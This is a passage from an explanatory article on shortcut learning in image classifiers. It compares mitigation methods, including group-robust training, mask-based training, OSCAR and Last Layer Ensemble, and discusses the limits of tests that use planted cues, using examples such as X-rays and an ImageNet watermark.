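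Their own remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, makes copies of the training pictures with either the background or the second object swapped. It trains one final layer for each kind of change and another for the originals, then combines their outputs. It reduced all three gaps, but only for cues the researchers already knew about and could edit.

Later results are mixed. Dembinsky and colleagues found that combining all four kinds of guidance often helped less than using the best one alone, but each of their datasets had only one planted cue. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* is more encouraging because it found gains on unfamiliar types of cue, although training on a mixture of many cues may have made it harder for a model to swap one shortcut for another.

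### What each method needs

The methods differ in the information they need, and this largely determines which cues they can reach.

| Method | Cue labels | Object masks | Reference model | Cues within reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group-robust training | Yes | No | No | Any labelled cue, if every group has pictures |
| Training on the object alone | No | Yes | No | Backgrounds and marks outside the object |
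| Penalty on the attribution map | No | Yes | No | The same in principle, but with weaker results |
| OSCAR | Yes | No | Yes | Cues in the same place in most pictures |
| Shortcut groups | Yes | No | Yes | Cues in a few recurring places |
| Last Layer Ensemble | No | For pasted objects | No | Known cues that software can change |

Masks do little against the other framing cues. Cutting out a star and leaving it in the top right corner preserves the position shortcut, and a cup cut out of its background still shows the camera angle. Group-robust training can handle position or viewpoint if someone labels that cue in the images and each class appears in every position or view. Otherwise, the training set needs new pictures, or edited ones such as the X-rays with a changed projection.

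OSCAR and its successor could also work poorly on viewpoint shortcuts. A different camera angle changes the object's own outline, so the attribute model and the reference model may both rely on the same regions. A map can show that a network uses the pixels of a cup, but not whether it relies on the cup's shape or the camera angle.

### Are planted cues too clean?

Planted cues are simpler than real ones, a limitation Dembinsky and colleagues acknowledge. A corner square is always in the same place, has nothing to do with the object and comes with perfect labels. The cues that identify a hospital may include a metal marker, the position of the shoulders and the machine's image processing, all at once. A method that removes the square may have no effect on these cues.

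Tests with planted cues are usually defended as a minimum requirement. If a penalty on attribution maps can't stop a network from using a coloured square, there is little reason to trust it with the traces a hospital leaves in its images. Passing such a test is much weaker evidence that a method will work elsewhere, because results can vary widely between datasets. With the same network, OSCAR's correction raised worst-group accuracy by 54 points on aligned faces but by only about 4 on X-rays.

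Researchers can also make the test more realistic by planting only the correlation, as in the face photographs and in the bottle study, where each manufacturer's pictures came from different phones. The cue is as complicated as in real data, and the researchers still know how strongly it predicts the label. But they no longer know exactly where the cue is, so they can't say whether a map is right or wrong as they could with a corner square.

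Some real shortcuts are as simple as planted ones. Li and colleagues found that many ImageNet training pictures of cartons have a Chinese watermark across the middle, while none of the carton pictures in the validation set do. When they added a similar watermark to every validation picture, a ResNet-50's accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points, while its accuracy over all classes fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. The watermark could have caused some of that fall by covering part of the object, but this can't explain the rise on cartons.
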